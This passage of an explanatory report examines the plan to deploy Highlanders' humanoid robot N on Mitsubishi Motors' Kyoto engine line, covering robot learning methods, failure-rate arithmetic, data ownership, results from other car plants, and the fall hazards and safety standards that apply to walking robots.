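Neither loss deals with the main weakness of imitation. The robot's mistakes can put it in situations that are missing from the training data because skilled operators never got into them. For example, the hand might arrive 2 millimeters to one side, leaving the pin leaning against the rim. No operator let that happen, so there is no recorded movement for it, and the network may simply push down as if the pin were in the hole. The pin then tilts further, and the next image is even less like anything in the data.

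If a robot never recovers from a mistake, the expected number of spoiled steps grows roughly with the square of the task's length. Let p be the chance of a mistake at each step and T the number of steps. A mistake at step t spoils the T − t steps that follow, so the expected total is about pT²/2. If p is 0.001 and T is 200, that is about 20 steps. A robot that recovered at once would spoil only pT steps, or 0.2. Real tasks fall somewhere between, because many small errors do no harm.

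Planning in chunks reduces the number of decisions, but the robot then takes longer to react to anything unexpected. A more direct remedy is to have a person watch the robot, take over when it goes wrong and guide it back, then use recordings of these corrections in the next round of training. SB Intuitions, a Japanese company on NEDO's list, plans to have its robot predict its own failures and stop, so that a remote operator can step in before anything breaks.

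Demonstrations also need to include force. Operators who can't feel what the robot touches tend to press too hard or move very slowly. In bilateral control, the operator feels the robot's contact forces, and the recording includes how hard a skilled person pressed. Tetsuya Ogata's group at Waseda University showed imitation learning with bilateral control at the Osaka Expo in August 2025. For fitting pins, an hour of this data is probably as useful as several hours of video.

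### Learning to walk in simulation

Walking suits a different method. In reinforcement learning, nobody shows the robot what to do. It tries movements, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually favors the movements that earned more. Training searches for parameters that maximize the expected total:

J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ]

The reward at step t, rₜ, might rise when the robot matches a commanded speed and fall when it wastes energy or tips over. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less. At 100 steps a second and γ = 0.99, a reward one second away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

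An untrained humanoid falls constantly, so developers train it in simulation, where thousands of copies can practice at once on a few graphics chips. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) describes a system that practiced drills modeled on human movement, played against itself for more than 140 simulated years, and then played on real robots. With 4,096 copies running at ordinary speed, 140 years of play would take less than two weeks. According to Imaizumi's report, Highlanders trains N's basic movements in Nvidia's Isaac simulators in hours rather than months.

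Training robots in simulation is an old idea, but for a long time it worked poorly on physical robots. According to *A Survey: Learning Embodied Intelligence from Physical Simulators and World Models* (2025), Morimoto and Doya trained a simulated three-link robot to stand up in 1998. Later work on simulated two-legged walking still did not suit physical machines, and the survey dates robust learned walking on Cassie, a real two-legged robot, to 2019.

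A simulator is always slightly wrong, which was part of the difficulty. Reinforcement learning can produce any movement that earns reward in the simulator, including movements that work only because of its errors. If the simulated floor has a friction coefficient of exactly 0.8, the robot may learn a stride that slips at 0.7.

Developers deal with this by changing the physics from one attempt to the next. They draw a set of conditions ξ at random, such as friction, limb weights, motor delay and sensor noise, and maximize the average reward over all of them:

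J(θ) = E_ξ[E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ | ξ]]

A stride that depends on one exact friction value now does badly in most attempts, so training drops it. If the real factory floor's friction lies within the range, it is one more variation for the controller to handle. Controllers that receive a short history of sensor readings can also adjust to the floor. A foot that just slid more than expected is a sign of low friction, and the network can learn to shorten the next step.

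The drawback of training on a wide range of conditions is that a controller that has to handle ice will also shuffle on dry concrete. Toyota's *Work on Humanoid Robots and Reinforcement Learning* describes a mixed approach that varies sensor noise and floor friction but fits the actuator model to measurements from the real robot. It seems better to fit whatever a developer can measure and vary the rest randomly.

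Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, used reinforcement learning and human motion data to train a two-legged robot. It weighs about 75 kilograms, the same as N, though it is only a lower body. It ran at 13 kilometers an hour with a 20 kg load, according to ZDNet Korea's *문워크에 축구까지…KAIST 휴머노이드 v0.7 공개*. The robot uses strong motors with little gearing. Ogata (2026), in *A Consideration of Robot Foundation Models as Embodied Intelligence*, credits cheap motors of this type, along with simulation, for the high standard of whole-body control.

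The same method is harder to apply to the pin. A foot meets the floor over a few square centimeters, and an error of a few millimeters hardly matters. A pin in a tight hole touches it at points that shift with every hundredth of a millimeter, and small errors in simulated friction determine whether the pin slides or sticks. Rewards are also rare, since almost every random movement leaves the pin outside the hole. Developers therefore commonly train the legs with rewards in simulation and the hands by imitation, then use rewards to refine the hands' movements.

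Companies have begun that polishing. The robot developer Humanoid says its reinforcement learning system brings its robots close to human dexterity, according to The Robot Report's *Humanoid says KinetIQ Ascend reinforcement learning approaches human-level dexterity* (2026). The article also shows a test in which the robot's arm drifted after long training. N's walk at the July press conference, which Toyo Keizai described as autonomous, is therefore evidence of one skill that the field has largely mastered, and it provides very little evidence of N's dexterity.

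### What laboratory tests have found

A robot foundation model is a large network that learns from many tasks, and often many robots, before a developer adapts it to a particular job. Nvidia's GR00T N1, released in March 2025, is one of the better documented, though Nvidia has since released newer versions. Nvidia tested it on the GR-1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Fourier, with tasks that included moving objects, opening and closing containers, handling industrial parts and working with a second robot. The robot had ten tries for most tasks. After training on the full set of demonstrations, GR00T N1 had an average success rate of 76.8%, compared with 46.4% for Diffusion Policy, a standard method that learns only from the task demonstrations.

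Before that task-specific training, the researchers tried the model on two jobs, 15 times each. It scored 11.5 out of 15, with partial credit, for passing an object from one hand to the other and putting it on a shelf. It scored 11 on the job with unfamiliar objects and containers. The small drop is encouraging, but 11 successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 48% to 89%. Many robot papers rely on samples of this size, so a difference of 10 percentage points between their results is often meaningless.

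Ogata's group has demonstrated a much longer run, though on familiar work. Over two weeks at the Osaka Expo, its humanoids folded T-shirts, trousers and other clothes 4,300 times, using learned control that turned sensor readings directly into movement. The group's summary gives no failure rate, so the total is better evidence of endurance than of accuracy. Still, folding about 300 items a day in front of visitors is a harder test than a short video, and cloth changes shape every time.

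More recent work has tried to improve performance in new places. OpenDriveLab, a robotics research group, summarized its papers for the 2026 RSS robotics conference. In one, people's first-person recordings of their own work, made without a robot, improved a humanoid's ability to walk and handle objects by 51%. In another, world models that let the robot improve its own behavior raised results on difficult hand tasks by 35% to 45%. These are gains over a baseline, so a robot that started with poor results could still fail too often for factory work despite a large gain.

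In November 2026, Kepler, a Chinese robot maker with no apparent link to Highlanders' model of the same name, reported results from an actual production line. Its humanoid loaded and unloaded a laser cutter without help in about 70% of cycles on the first day after the line sped up, and in 95% after a week of further training, according to 千龙网's *锚定长程工业任务自主进化，开普勒发布“星轨”Kepler-IRSI-5.0* (2026). At 95%, the robot would still need help in 50 of every 1,000 cycles.

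### More data or better algorithms

Researchers disagree about what would close that gap, and some think robots mainly lack data. Language models learned from existing text, but nobody had been recording the forces in a worker's fingers. Matsuo Lab's *Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory of the University of Tokyo collaborates with AIRoA* (2025) announced large-scale data collection for a Japanese robot foundation model. Telexistence, another company on NEDO's list, says robots can't improve without data from real workplaces, but can't get into those workplaces until they improve. It plans to collect the data first in replicas of shops and warehouses.

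The robot maker Atom has set targets that reflect this view. With 10,000 hours of data and 30 robots, it aims for 75% success in familiar conditions and 60% in new ones. By September 2029, with 150,000 hours and 200 robots, it aims for 90% and 75%. Meeting these targets would mean cutting failures in familiar conditions from 25% to 10% with 15 times as much data, though Atom also plans to improve its model along the way. If failures kept falling at the same rate with each increase in data, reaching 1% would take about 900 times as much data as the 2029 target, or some 135 million hours.

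That arithmetic is a good reason to look for better algorithms. SB Intuitions says that pursuing 100% success by adding more data is for companies with capital, and that it conflicts with factories' need for cheap installation. It plans to use 10,000 hours of data and reinforcement learning, and aims for 80% success from the model alone and 95% with failure prediction and remote help. Takayuki Osa of the research institute RIKEN sees algorithms that learn good movements from limited data as a possible Japanese advantage (RIKEN AIP, 2026). Muso Action, a logistics robot company, would use fixed rules for routine motions and AI only for difficult ones.

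The GR00T N1 tests provide some evidence that both better algorithms and more data help. With a tenth of the demonstrations, the model succeeded 42.6% of the time, nearly matching Diffusion Policy trained on all of them. Diffusion Policy succeeded only 10.2% of the time when trained on the same tenth. But much of GR00T's advantage came from earlier training on other robots, human videos and simulation, which amounts to more data of a cheaper kind. Using all the demonstrations instead of a tenth also raised GR00T's success rate by 34 percentage points.

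XNOVA, which is developing robots to use power tools on building sites, plans to test this by collecting data from 3,000 hours of work, adding training data in steps and measuring how performance changes. Such results would be more useful than the current argument because the answer probably differs by task. For the pin, more video from a camera that can't resolve the gap would help very little, but touch sensors and a few hundred well-recorded corrections might help a lot.

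Masuoka is betting mainly on data. In a month of 20 eight-hour workdays, a thousand robots would record 160,000 hours, more than Atom hopes to collect by 2029. But this comparison overstates Highlanders' advantage, because a robot repeating a job it already does well produces hours of nearly identical recordings. The valuable recordings show a person teaching the robot how to recover when something goes wrong, and someone at Mitsubishi or Highlanders would have to be there to teach it.

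## Factory work and the data it produces

Mitsubishi Motors plans to put its first humanoids on an engine line at the Kyoto plant. Its aim is largely to collect data for developing robots specialized in car-making, according to humanoid.guide's summary of the Kyodo report. A robot can produce useful data even when it works poorly, so this first deployment could meet Mitsubishi's main goal even if no robot matches a human worker.

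### The jobs on the engine line

The robots' location is much better established than their tasks. Kato has pointed to compact work areas where people still place parts by hand, according to newmobility.news, but told Kyodo that the company was still considering how to use the robots while it assessed their performance. Humanoid.guide noted that Assembly Magazine's report included no confirmed tasks.

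Children touring the engine plant in August 2026 tried tightening screws and used a device with a sensor that reacts when a worker takes the wrong part, according to the Kyoto Labour Bureau's account. Choosing between similar parts is probably a routine source of error on the line. But the tour is weak evidence of which tasks Mitsubishi would give a robot, because hosts of a children's tour pick activities that are safe and fun.

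These jobs vary a lot in difficulty. A robot that carries a part from a rack to a bench can be a centimeter off without harm. Setting the part in a tray may require accuracy of a few millimeters, and fitting a pin into an engine block may require a few hundredths of a millimeter. Picking the right part depends mostly on vision, the AI's most mature capability. Mitsubishi would be wise to start with carrying and placing parts and leave close fits to people for now.

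### Why people still do them

The jobs still done by hand on an engine line are the ones left over after decades of automation. Engineers had good reason to automate the easy jobs first, so the humanoids will start with jobs that are hard to automate.

A conventional factory arm repeats a stored path, often to within a tenth of a millimeter, so it works only if every part is at a known position and angle. The factory has to buy feeders or fixtures to position the parts, bolt the arm down and usually fence it off. A station built around one standing worker may not have room for all this. Rebuilding a plant designed for people to suit conventional automation often costs more than the machine, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech article on humanoids in car plants.

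The other obstacle is variation. *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026), by Figure, the American maker of the humanoids at BMW, describes carts and bins that never stop in quite the same place and parts that shift, turn or hide one another. A robot that repeats a fixed series of movements can't handle this variation. But Figure sells humanoids, and comparing them only with such robots makes them look better. An arm with a camera can also find a part that has moved and correct its path, and small arms that can work without a safety fence have been on the market for well over a decade.

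In Kyoto, N's main competitor may therefore be a camera-guided arm on a cart, which can run on mains power. N would have an advantage if it moved between several stations during a shift, or if the job needed two five-fingered hands.

Conventional robot arms also remain far ahead of humanoids at heavy, unchanging work. Fanuc's R-2000, a spot-welding robot, handles about 210 kilograms. AEON, a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon Robotics, carries up to 10 kilograms, according to Potter in *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers*.

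### Ten steps at 99%

Suppose that placing a part takes ten steps: find it, reach, grasp, lift, check the grip, turn, carry, line up, place and let go. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and one failed step spoils the task, the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

A robot that makes one attempt a minute makes 480 in an eight-hour shift and fails about 46 of them, or roughly one every ten minutes. If a person needs two minutes to fix each failure, the robot takes up 92 minutes of that person's shift. One person could look after at most five such robots, and fewer in practice because some failures would overlap.

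The stops can also delay the rest of the line. Takt time is the time available to finish each unit if a line is to meet its target. If it is one minute, a two-minute stop delays the engines behind it unless there is a buffer of finished work between stations.

Recovery without human help changes these numbers more than anything else. Let d be the share of failed steps that the robot notices and r the share of those that it then fixes. The task succeeds with probability

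P = (1 − 0.01 × (1 − d·r))¹⁰

| Recovery by the robot | Task success | Failures in 480 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 46 |
| Notices 80% of failed steps, fixes 90% of those | 97.2% | 13 |
| Notices all, fixes 90% | 99.0% | 5 |
| Notices all, fixes 99% | 99.9% | About 1 every two shifts |

A robot that detects every failed step and fixes nine in ten leaves as many failures uncorrected as one that makes a tenth as many mistakes but never recovers. Recovery is probably easier to achieve than a tenfold cut in mistakes, although it takes time. If 48 steps failed per shift and each retry took 15 seconds, the robot would spend 12 minutes of the shift on retries.

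When the robot detects only 80% of its failures, nine or ten of the 13 spoiled tasks are ones where it missed a failure and kept working. The engine then moves down the line with a part missing or crooked. A robot that stops and waits for help delays work by a few minutes, while an undetected mistake could require taking an engine apart. For engine work, the share of failures the robot detects may be more useful than its success rate.

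The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but in a factory they often aren't. A worn fingertip or a batch of oily parts can spoil dozens of attempts in a row. The average could still be 46 a shift, but the person in charge would see few failures for several days and then a large number in one morning.

### From a failure to a new version

The companies have described their cycle of work and retraining only in outline, but BMW has given more detail about its own. At its component plant in Landshut, Germany, workers demonstrate a task while cameras, motion-capture suits and data gloves record them, according to Seidel in *BMW Group Plant Landshut develops software for humanoid robotics in component production*. BMW also feeds data from real production into simulations. It tests new methods away from the running line, then in pilot projects, and then expands their use in stages.

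In Kyoto, engineers would begin a similar cycle by choosing a station and defining success, for example as "the right part, fully seated, within 50 seconds". After trials on a spare bench, the robot would start work with a person nearby. Its computer would save the camera images, joint positions, forces and commands from each attempt.

Each recording then needs a label, because a network can't learn much from an unmarked failure. Some labels could be automatic. A sensor like the one on the children's tour could flag a wrong part, and a screwdriver that measures turning force could flag a loose screw. Other faults appear later. If an engine fails a leak test an hour after the robot handled it, someone has to use the engine's serial number to find the right recording.

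Engineers would next sort the failures by cause. More images may help if the robot mistook one bracket for another, but a worn finger joint would need repair. For failures that training can fix, operators would demonstrate the correct recovery. The developers would then retrain the network on both new and old recordings, because a network trained only on its latest mistakes can lose skills it already had.

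Engineers have to test the new version before installing it on every robot. They can run it in simulation and on the bench, then on one robot on the line, with the old version ready to reload. They need about 435 attempts with each version, or most of a shift, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 90% to 95% success, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting an improvement from 99% to 99.5% with the same chance and risk takes about 4,700 attempts with each, or nearly ten shifts.

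Failures also become scarcer as the robot improves, so the cycle slows as the robot approaches the reliability a factory needs. In a month of 20 shifts, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time produces about 960 failures to learn from, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time produces about ten.

This is the best argument for Masuoka's plan to learn from a large fleet. A hundred robots doing the same job, or very similar ones, could make 4,700 attempts in under an hour, but an engine line may not have a hundred similar stations.

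### What the recordings would teach

Data from the line could teach the AI things that are hard to simulate, such as how hard to press a gasket, how parts differ between batches, and what a slightly wrong grip feels like before the part drops. It would also show which of the robot's components wear out. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, the forearm was the part of Figure 02, Figure's earlier humanoid, that had the most hardware failures, according to the company's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. Heat and tight packaging made the forearm hard to design. Figure removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist, but only in the next model, Figure 03.

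Highlanders could run into the same problem. A software fix can reach every robot overnight, whereas a new forearm has to go through design, testing and purchasing. If a joint turns out to be weak when the robots start on the engine line, which is due in mid-2027, the Kyoto factory may already have built hundreds of robots with it.

The recordings would all come from one set of buildings, with mostly flat floors, steady lighting, trained staff and a limited range of parts. Some of what the robot learned there about gripping metal would carry over to a warehouse, but it would learn almost nothing about wet stairs, loose cables or boxes that customers leave in the aisle. Highlanders also wants to sell robots for infrastructure and defense work, for which the Kyoto data would be even less useful.

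Mitsubishi could measure fairly cheaply how much of a robot's skill is specific to the station where it was trained. It could run a model trained on the Kyoto line at its car plant in Okazaki, on a similar job with different parts, and compare the success rate before any further training with the rate in Kyoto.

### Who may use them

Neither company has said who will own the data. Mitsubishi Motors said in its July release that it would accumulate the operational data and know-how, while Jiji Press reported that the two companies would. The release doesn't rule out sharing the data with Highlanders, whose business plan depends on learning from robots at work. If Mitsubishi kept the data to itself, Highlanders would lose much of the benefit of having a carmaker as its first customer.

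A contract would probably have to settle rights to the data, because Japan's Civil Code limits ownership to physical things. It would need to cover the raw recordings, the labels engineers add to them, and the parameters of any network trained on both. The parameters are the hardest to divide. Once Highlanders has trained a general model on Kyoto data, it can't easily remove Mitsubishi's contribution, and a later version could help a rival carmaker build engines.

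BMW is trying to keep more control. It is connecting robots from different suppliers to its own software and wants to decide how they learn, according to newmobility.news' *BMW develops the ‘brains’ for humanoid factory robots* (2026). Seidel writes that this approach should eventually allow skills to move from one robot system to another. A carmaker could then change suppliers without teaching every task again.

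Mitsubishi has less reason to worry about this than BMW, because it owns part of Highlanders and would share in the profit if the startup sold better robots to others. A reasonable compromise would let Highlanders train on the data but not share the recordings with others, and would give Mitsubishi each improved model first. There is no public information on whether the companies have discussed such terms.

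### Results from other car factories

Figure 02's work in Spartanburg is the best-documented humanoid trial in a car factory. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where conventional arms welded them. It had two seconds to place each part to within 5 millimeters. Figure reports that the robot worked ten-hour weekday shifts, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts for over 30,000 cars. Based on these totals, it completed roughly one three-part cycle per car.

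Figure also published its targets: a full cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 for loading, correct placement of all three parts in more than 99% of cycles, and no human interventions during a shift. It hasn't published the rates it achieved, which may mean it missed at least one target.

Figure 02 loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, according to volny.centrum.cz. A robot that completed a three-part cycle every 84 seconds would load about 129 an hour, so Figure 02 averaged only 56% of that pace. Figure doesn't define running time, so the robot may have been too slow or may have spent much of its time waiting for the line. It is also unclear how a person would have done at the same station because, according to the Czech article, carmakers publish almost no direct comparisons with human workers.

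BMW Group gives the same totals and adds that movements learned in the laboratory transferred to stable shift work faster than it had expected. This report from the customer is encouraging, but BMW was also a partner in the project, and neither company cites an independent measurement. BMW deliberately chose its body shop, which was already highly automated and had staff used to new machines. The Kyoto stations, by contrast, are candidates because they haven't been automated, and some of the work there may need far finer placement than 5 millimeters.

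The other trials have produced fewer numbers.

| Plant | Robot | Task | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, Spartanburg, 2025 | Figure 02 | Loading sheet metal for welding | 1,250+ hours and 90,000+ parts; no success or intervention rate |
| BMW, Spartanburg, 2026 | Figure 03 | Sorting parts into assembly order | Demonstration only |
| BMW, Leipzig, 2026 | AEON | Battery assembly and component production | Not reported |
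| Toyota, Woodstock, Canada | Digit | Handling plastic bins | Year-long pilot with three robots, then an order for seven; no hours, speed or intervention rate |
| Volvo, Ghent, Belgium, 2026 | AEON | Placing parts in two fixtures | Still in training |

Toyota's trial is the strongest evidence that a carmaker found a humanoid worth paying for. After a year with three of Agility Robotics' Digit robots, Toyota's Canadian company agreed to lease seven, according to *Toyota Canada will Deploy Agility’s Digit at Ontario Plant*. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Toyota Canada signs humanoid robot deal with Agility* reported that their first job was to handle bins and that Toyota planned to start using them in April 2026. Toyota's Tim Hollander said in Agility's statement that the company had evaluated a number of robots before choosing Digit. Still, seven robots is a small order for Toyota's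 largest manufacturing operation outside Japan, and moving bins is much easier than assembling engines.

BMW's newer projects involve more varied work. In Spartanburg, Figure 03 has to pick unsorted parts from large containers and put them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them, according to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. This is closer to the picking and carrying that Mitsubishi might try. Figure 03 has cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its hands, perhaps partly because of experience with Figure 02. Torka's announcement contains no results.

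BMW began its pilot with AEON in Leipzig in June, according to dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026). It had already assessed the robot on paper and tested it in a laboratory and in a short trial at the plant. The investor site aktiencheck's *BMW Aktie* (2026) mentions two robots and a goal of regular production work by the end of 2026, and notes that BMW has not confirmed reaching it. Volvo is taking a similar approach in Ghent. Potter reported in late November that Volvo's robots were still learning, with a wider pilot due in the first half of 2027 and real production work by the middle of that year, around the same time as Mitsubishi's.

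Reports on Hyundai describe plans more than results. Boston Dynamics' Atlas would first sort parts in Georgia and do more complex assembly later, according to Soha's *Các hãng xe lớn đẩy mạnh ứng dụng robot hình người*. Hyundai, BMW and Toyota have all chosen moving or sorting parts as an early job for humanoids. If Mitsubishi starts with close-fitting engine parts, it will be attempting a harder task than any of the three has documented.

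### Designing the car for the robot

Honda is considering designing future vehicles for humanoids to assemble, according to an Automotive News report quoted in Jalopnik's *Honda And Toyota Want A Robotic Future* (2026). The same report describes trials by Toyota and Honda in Japanese factories, on jobs from installing wiring to final inspection.

The Greek motoring site Autotypos gives the example of a wiring connector behind the dashboard. A person can reach past other parts, find the connector by touch and feel it click into place. A robot has to locate it, squeeze its hand through the gap and judge how hard to push. Much of the difficulty would disappear if designers moved the connector somewhere easier to reach or made it simpler to attach. Honda hasn't announced any specific design changes.

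Honda's chief executive, Toshihiro Mibe, said that the company was very far from having humanoids work throughout a factory but would start adapting its designs early in development, according to Río Negro's *Honda prepara sus fábricas para la llegada de los robots*. Honda plans to commercialize its multi-fingered hand for manufacturing in the early 2030s, as Japan Today's *Honda revives robotics ambitions after ASIMO* reported.

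Small design changes can prevent many failures. A sloped rim 2 millimeters wide around a tight hole would steer a pin towards the center even if the camera had guided it only to the nearest millimeter. Cutting a job from ten steps to five, each with a 99% success rate, would reduce failures from 46 a shift to about 24 without any improvement in the AI.

But a car that is easier for a humanoid to assemble is usually easier for a conventional arm too. If the connector is in plain view and always at the same angle, a factory may not need a five-fingered hand or a vision-language-action model to attach it. Honda's approach could reduce the number of jobs for which a humanoid is the best choice.

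Mitsubishi has less freedom to redesign the engine in 2027, because changing one already in production requires new tooling and durability tests. It can change the station much sooner by adding trays that hold parts at a fixed angle, better lighting, and guides that steer parts into place. Those changes would help the camera-guided arm on a cart as much as they would help N.

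## Safety of a walking robot near people

An arm on a cart is also easier to stop safely than N. Pressing its emergency stop button cuts the power, and brakes hold the arm in place. N has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so if its power is cut, the 75-kilogram robot could fall on the person who pressed the button. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, called such falls a new hazard that safety rules have to cover, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

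### How hard N could fall

If N's center of mass drops 0.8 meters, from about a meter above the floor to 0.2 meters, the fall releases

E = mgh = 75 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 590 joules

A 5 kg part would have to fall 12 meters to land with that much energy. An arm and a part weighing 7 kg together carry only 3.5 joules when moving at 1 meter a second.

If N's joints lock, it tips over stiffly. From a lean of 2 degrees, it would reach the floor in about a second and a half, and its head would land at roughly 7 meters a second, or 25 kilometers an hour. If the joints go limp, the legs fold and the body could come down in about half a second, though closer to its own feet. A person standing nearby might have time to step away from the slower, stiff fall, but someone leaning over an engine probably wouldn't.

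In an emergency, a machine can cut its power at once, brake under control and then cut the power, or brake and leave the power on. Cutting the power at once makes N fall. Leaving it on lets N balance, but software that may have caused the emergency still controls the motors. Braking and then cutting the power is the best compromise, provided N uses the time to get close to the floor.

Highlanders has not published how often N falls. Japan's economy ministry listed stable walking as an unsolved problem for legged robots, even in simple surroundings, in *AIロボティクス戦略とロードマップについて* (2026). A robot can walk well in a demonstration and still fall too often to work beside people. If each robot fell once per 1,000 hours, a thousand robots working eight hours a day would fall eight times a day in total.

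### Ways to protect people, and what they cost

The simplest protection is a fence, which costs little but takes up space and prevents the robot from handing parts to a person or sharing a bench with one.

Sensors can replace the fence. In an example from MHLW, Japan's labor ministry, a laser scanner covers two zones around a robot. The controller slows the robot when a person enters the outer zone and stops it when the person reaches the inner one. Leaving out allowances for sensor error, the inner zone has to extend at least

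S = v × (t₁ + t₂) + d

Here v is the person's speed, usually taken as 1.6 meters a second, t₁ is the time to detect the person, t₂ is the time to stop, and d is how far the robot moves before it stops. An arm that moves at 1 meter a second, with a detection time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, must stay about 0.9 meters from a person. If N also moves at 1 meter a second but takes 1.5 seconds to stop and crouch, it needs 3.4 meters. If it could still fall over at full length, its height has to be added, which brings the distance to more than 5 meters. On a busy engine line, people would be that close so often that N would be stopped for much of its shift.

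A robot that moves slowly near people does less harm if it hits someone. At a quarter of the speed, its arm has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy, but carrying a part takes four times as long. Walking slowly doesn't change the 590 joules released if the robot falls.

An earlier guideline, cited in slides from MHLW, limited contact force to 150 newtons. Under that limit, N could hold a 3 kg part, which weighs 29 newtons, but couldn't press in a tight pin that needed 300 newtons. Limiting the force of the arms also wouldn't protect a person if the robot fell on them. If the person absorbed only a tenth of the fall's energy over 10 centimeters, the average force would be 590 newtons.

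Crouching reduces the energy of a fall. If N lowers its center of mass by half a meter before the power goes off, it has 0.3 meters left to fall, which releases 220 joules. Even at 900 watts, two seconds of crouching uses only half a watt-hour, so a small reserve battery would be enough if the main one failed. The drawback is mostly lost time. If 100 people a shift came close enough to make N crouch, and it needed ten seconds to go down and get up again, it would lose about 17 minutes per shift. When N can't avoid falling, it could fold its arms and turn away from people, at the risk of damaging itself.

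All of these measures except the fence depend on detecting danger and responding correctly, and it would be unwise to leave that to the learned AI. Factories normally use a separate safety controller with its own sensors and fixed rules. According to the MHLW slides, the 2011 edition of the main industrial robot standard requires that no single fault can disable a safety function. The circuits must also reach performance level d, a reliability grade that allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours.

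A developer would need about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a learned controller was that reliable. A thousand robots working 160 hours a month would take 19 months to accumulate those hours, and retraining the network would restart the count. Highlanders wants to retrain its AI often, so a separate safety controller is even more important for N.

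A conventional robot arm's safety controller only has to cut the power. N's controller would also have to lower the robot safely to the floor, so it would need reliable balance sensors and a crouching program that works without Kepler. That means duplicate parts, more testing and some stops caused by false sensor alarms. It is not publicly known whether N has such a system.

The MR-1, a fixed arm from Mantis Robotics, moves at up to 10 meters a second and slows down when its sensors detect someone approaching (Mantis Robotics, 2026). The company says it fits in the space of a human worker. A Finnish certification company has certified it to the industrial robot standard and the standard for safety circuits. Mantis says the same technology could make humanoids safe too. The sensing might carry over to N, but N can't simply stop as the MR-1 can.

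### The gap in the international standards

In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published a new edition of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. The standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers emergency stops, limits on speed and force, and work alongside people. The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and a method for measuring the greatest force an arm can exert. It doesn't cover hazards from mobility when an arm is part of a moving platform, so it could apply to N's arms without addressing the risk of N falling.

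The other existing standards don't fill the gap either, according to the proposal for a new one on the website of BSI, the British standards body.

| Standard | Subject | Gap for a walking factory robot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from mobility |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes robots that balance actively |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Doesn't cover industrial workplaces |
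| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Still a draft |

The proposed solution is a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. By June 2026 the committee had begun reviewing a draft, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. National standards bodies still have to vote on it. Franklin said more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard and aiming to publish it around May 2028. A second part, on installing these robots in a workplace, is to follow.

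If the reported schedule holds, the Kyoto plant will by then have been making robots for more than a year and may have built several thousand. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 doesn't apply to robots made before its publication. If ISO 25785-1 has the same exemption, it would not cover any of those robots.

The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are entirely under an operator's control. N could therefore be excluded while a person steers it to record training examples but covered when it walks on its own, although a fall would be just as hard in both cases.

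### Japan's workplace rules

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. In Japan, the legal duty falls on the employer, which in Kyoto would be Mitsubishi. Japan added its industrial robot rules in 1983, after the death of factory worker Kenji Urada, according to a research report by 藤森 (Fujimori). Article 150-4 of the safety regulations requires a fence, an enclosure or another protective measure wherever contact with a running robot could endanger workers.

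According to a summary by JARA (2018), the Japanese robot industry's association, the rules define an industrial robot as a machine that moves its manipulator automatically using stored information. They exempt machines under development and those whose largest motor has a rated output of 80 watts or less. N's largest motor almost certainly exceeds that limit, since a motor that supplies 0.5 newton-meters at 3,000 turns a minute, like the one in the earlier shoulder example, delivers about 157 watts. The development exemption might cover trials on a spare bench, but it would be a weak argument for robots on a production line.

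MHLW's *産業用ロボットと人との協働作業が可能となる安全基準を明確化しました* (2013) describes two ways for people to work with industrial robots without a fence. The employer can carry out a risk assessment, reduce the hazards and record that contact no longer endangers anyone. Alternatively, it can use a robot whose design, manufacture and installation all meet ISO 10218, with a technical file and a declaration of conformity to prove it.

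Neither the assessment nor the ISO standard fits N well. The assessment has to consider the robot's force and kinetic energy, and whether it could trap a person. One of the ministry's examples of acceptable force and energy is a robot whose construction keeps both below harmful levels without relying on its controls. A 75 kg robot that needs software to stay upright can't meet that description. The ministry's notice refers to the 2011 editions of ISO 10218, which don't cover walking.

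Mitsubishi could still argue that scanners, crouching and restricted areas are enough, since the article allows measures other than a fence. A fence would be much easier to justify for the first robots, but it would weaken the main argument for a human-shaped robot, which is that the workplace can stay as it is.

The rules may change. In a June 2025 plan, reproduced in MHLW's *規制改革実施計画等について*, the cabinet told the ministry to set up an expert panel on machines that run remotely or autonomously. In the first half of 2026, the panel was to sort out the issues, including what safety duties each kind of work requires. The plan set no fixed date for the legal changes.

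### Batteries, hacking and mistaken AI

N's battery holds far more energy than a fall releases. A two-hour battery for a robot its size would store about 1.4 to 1.8 kilowatt-hours, or 5 to 6.5 million joules. If a fall crushes a lithium-ion cell, a short circuit can heat it until it releases burning gas and triggers the same reaction in the cells around it. A stronger casing and barriers between cells reduce the risk but make the robot heavier. Panasonic, which plans to start making humanoids in 2029, has named battery fire as a safety concern, according to Báo Mới's *Nhật Bản đẩy mạnh phát triển robot hình người sử dụng AI*. If Mitsubishi swapped batteries several times a shift, it would also have to store and charge spares, preferably well away from the production line.

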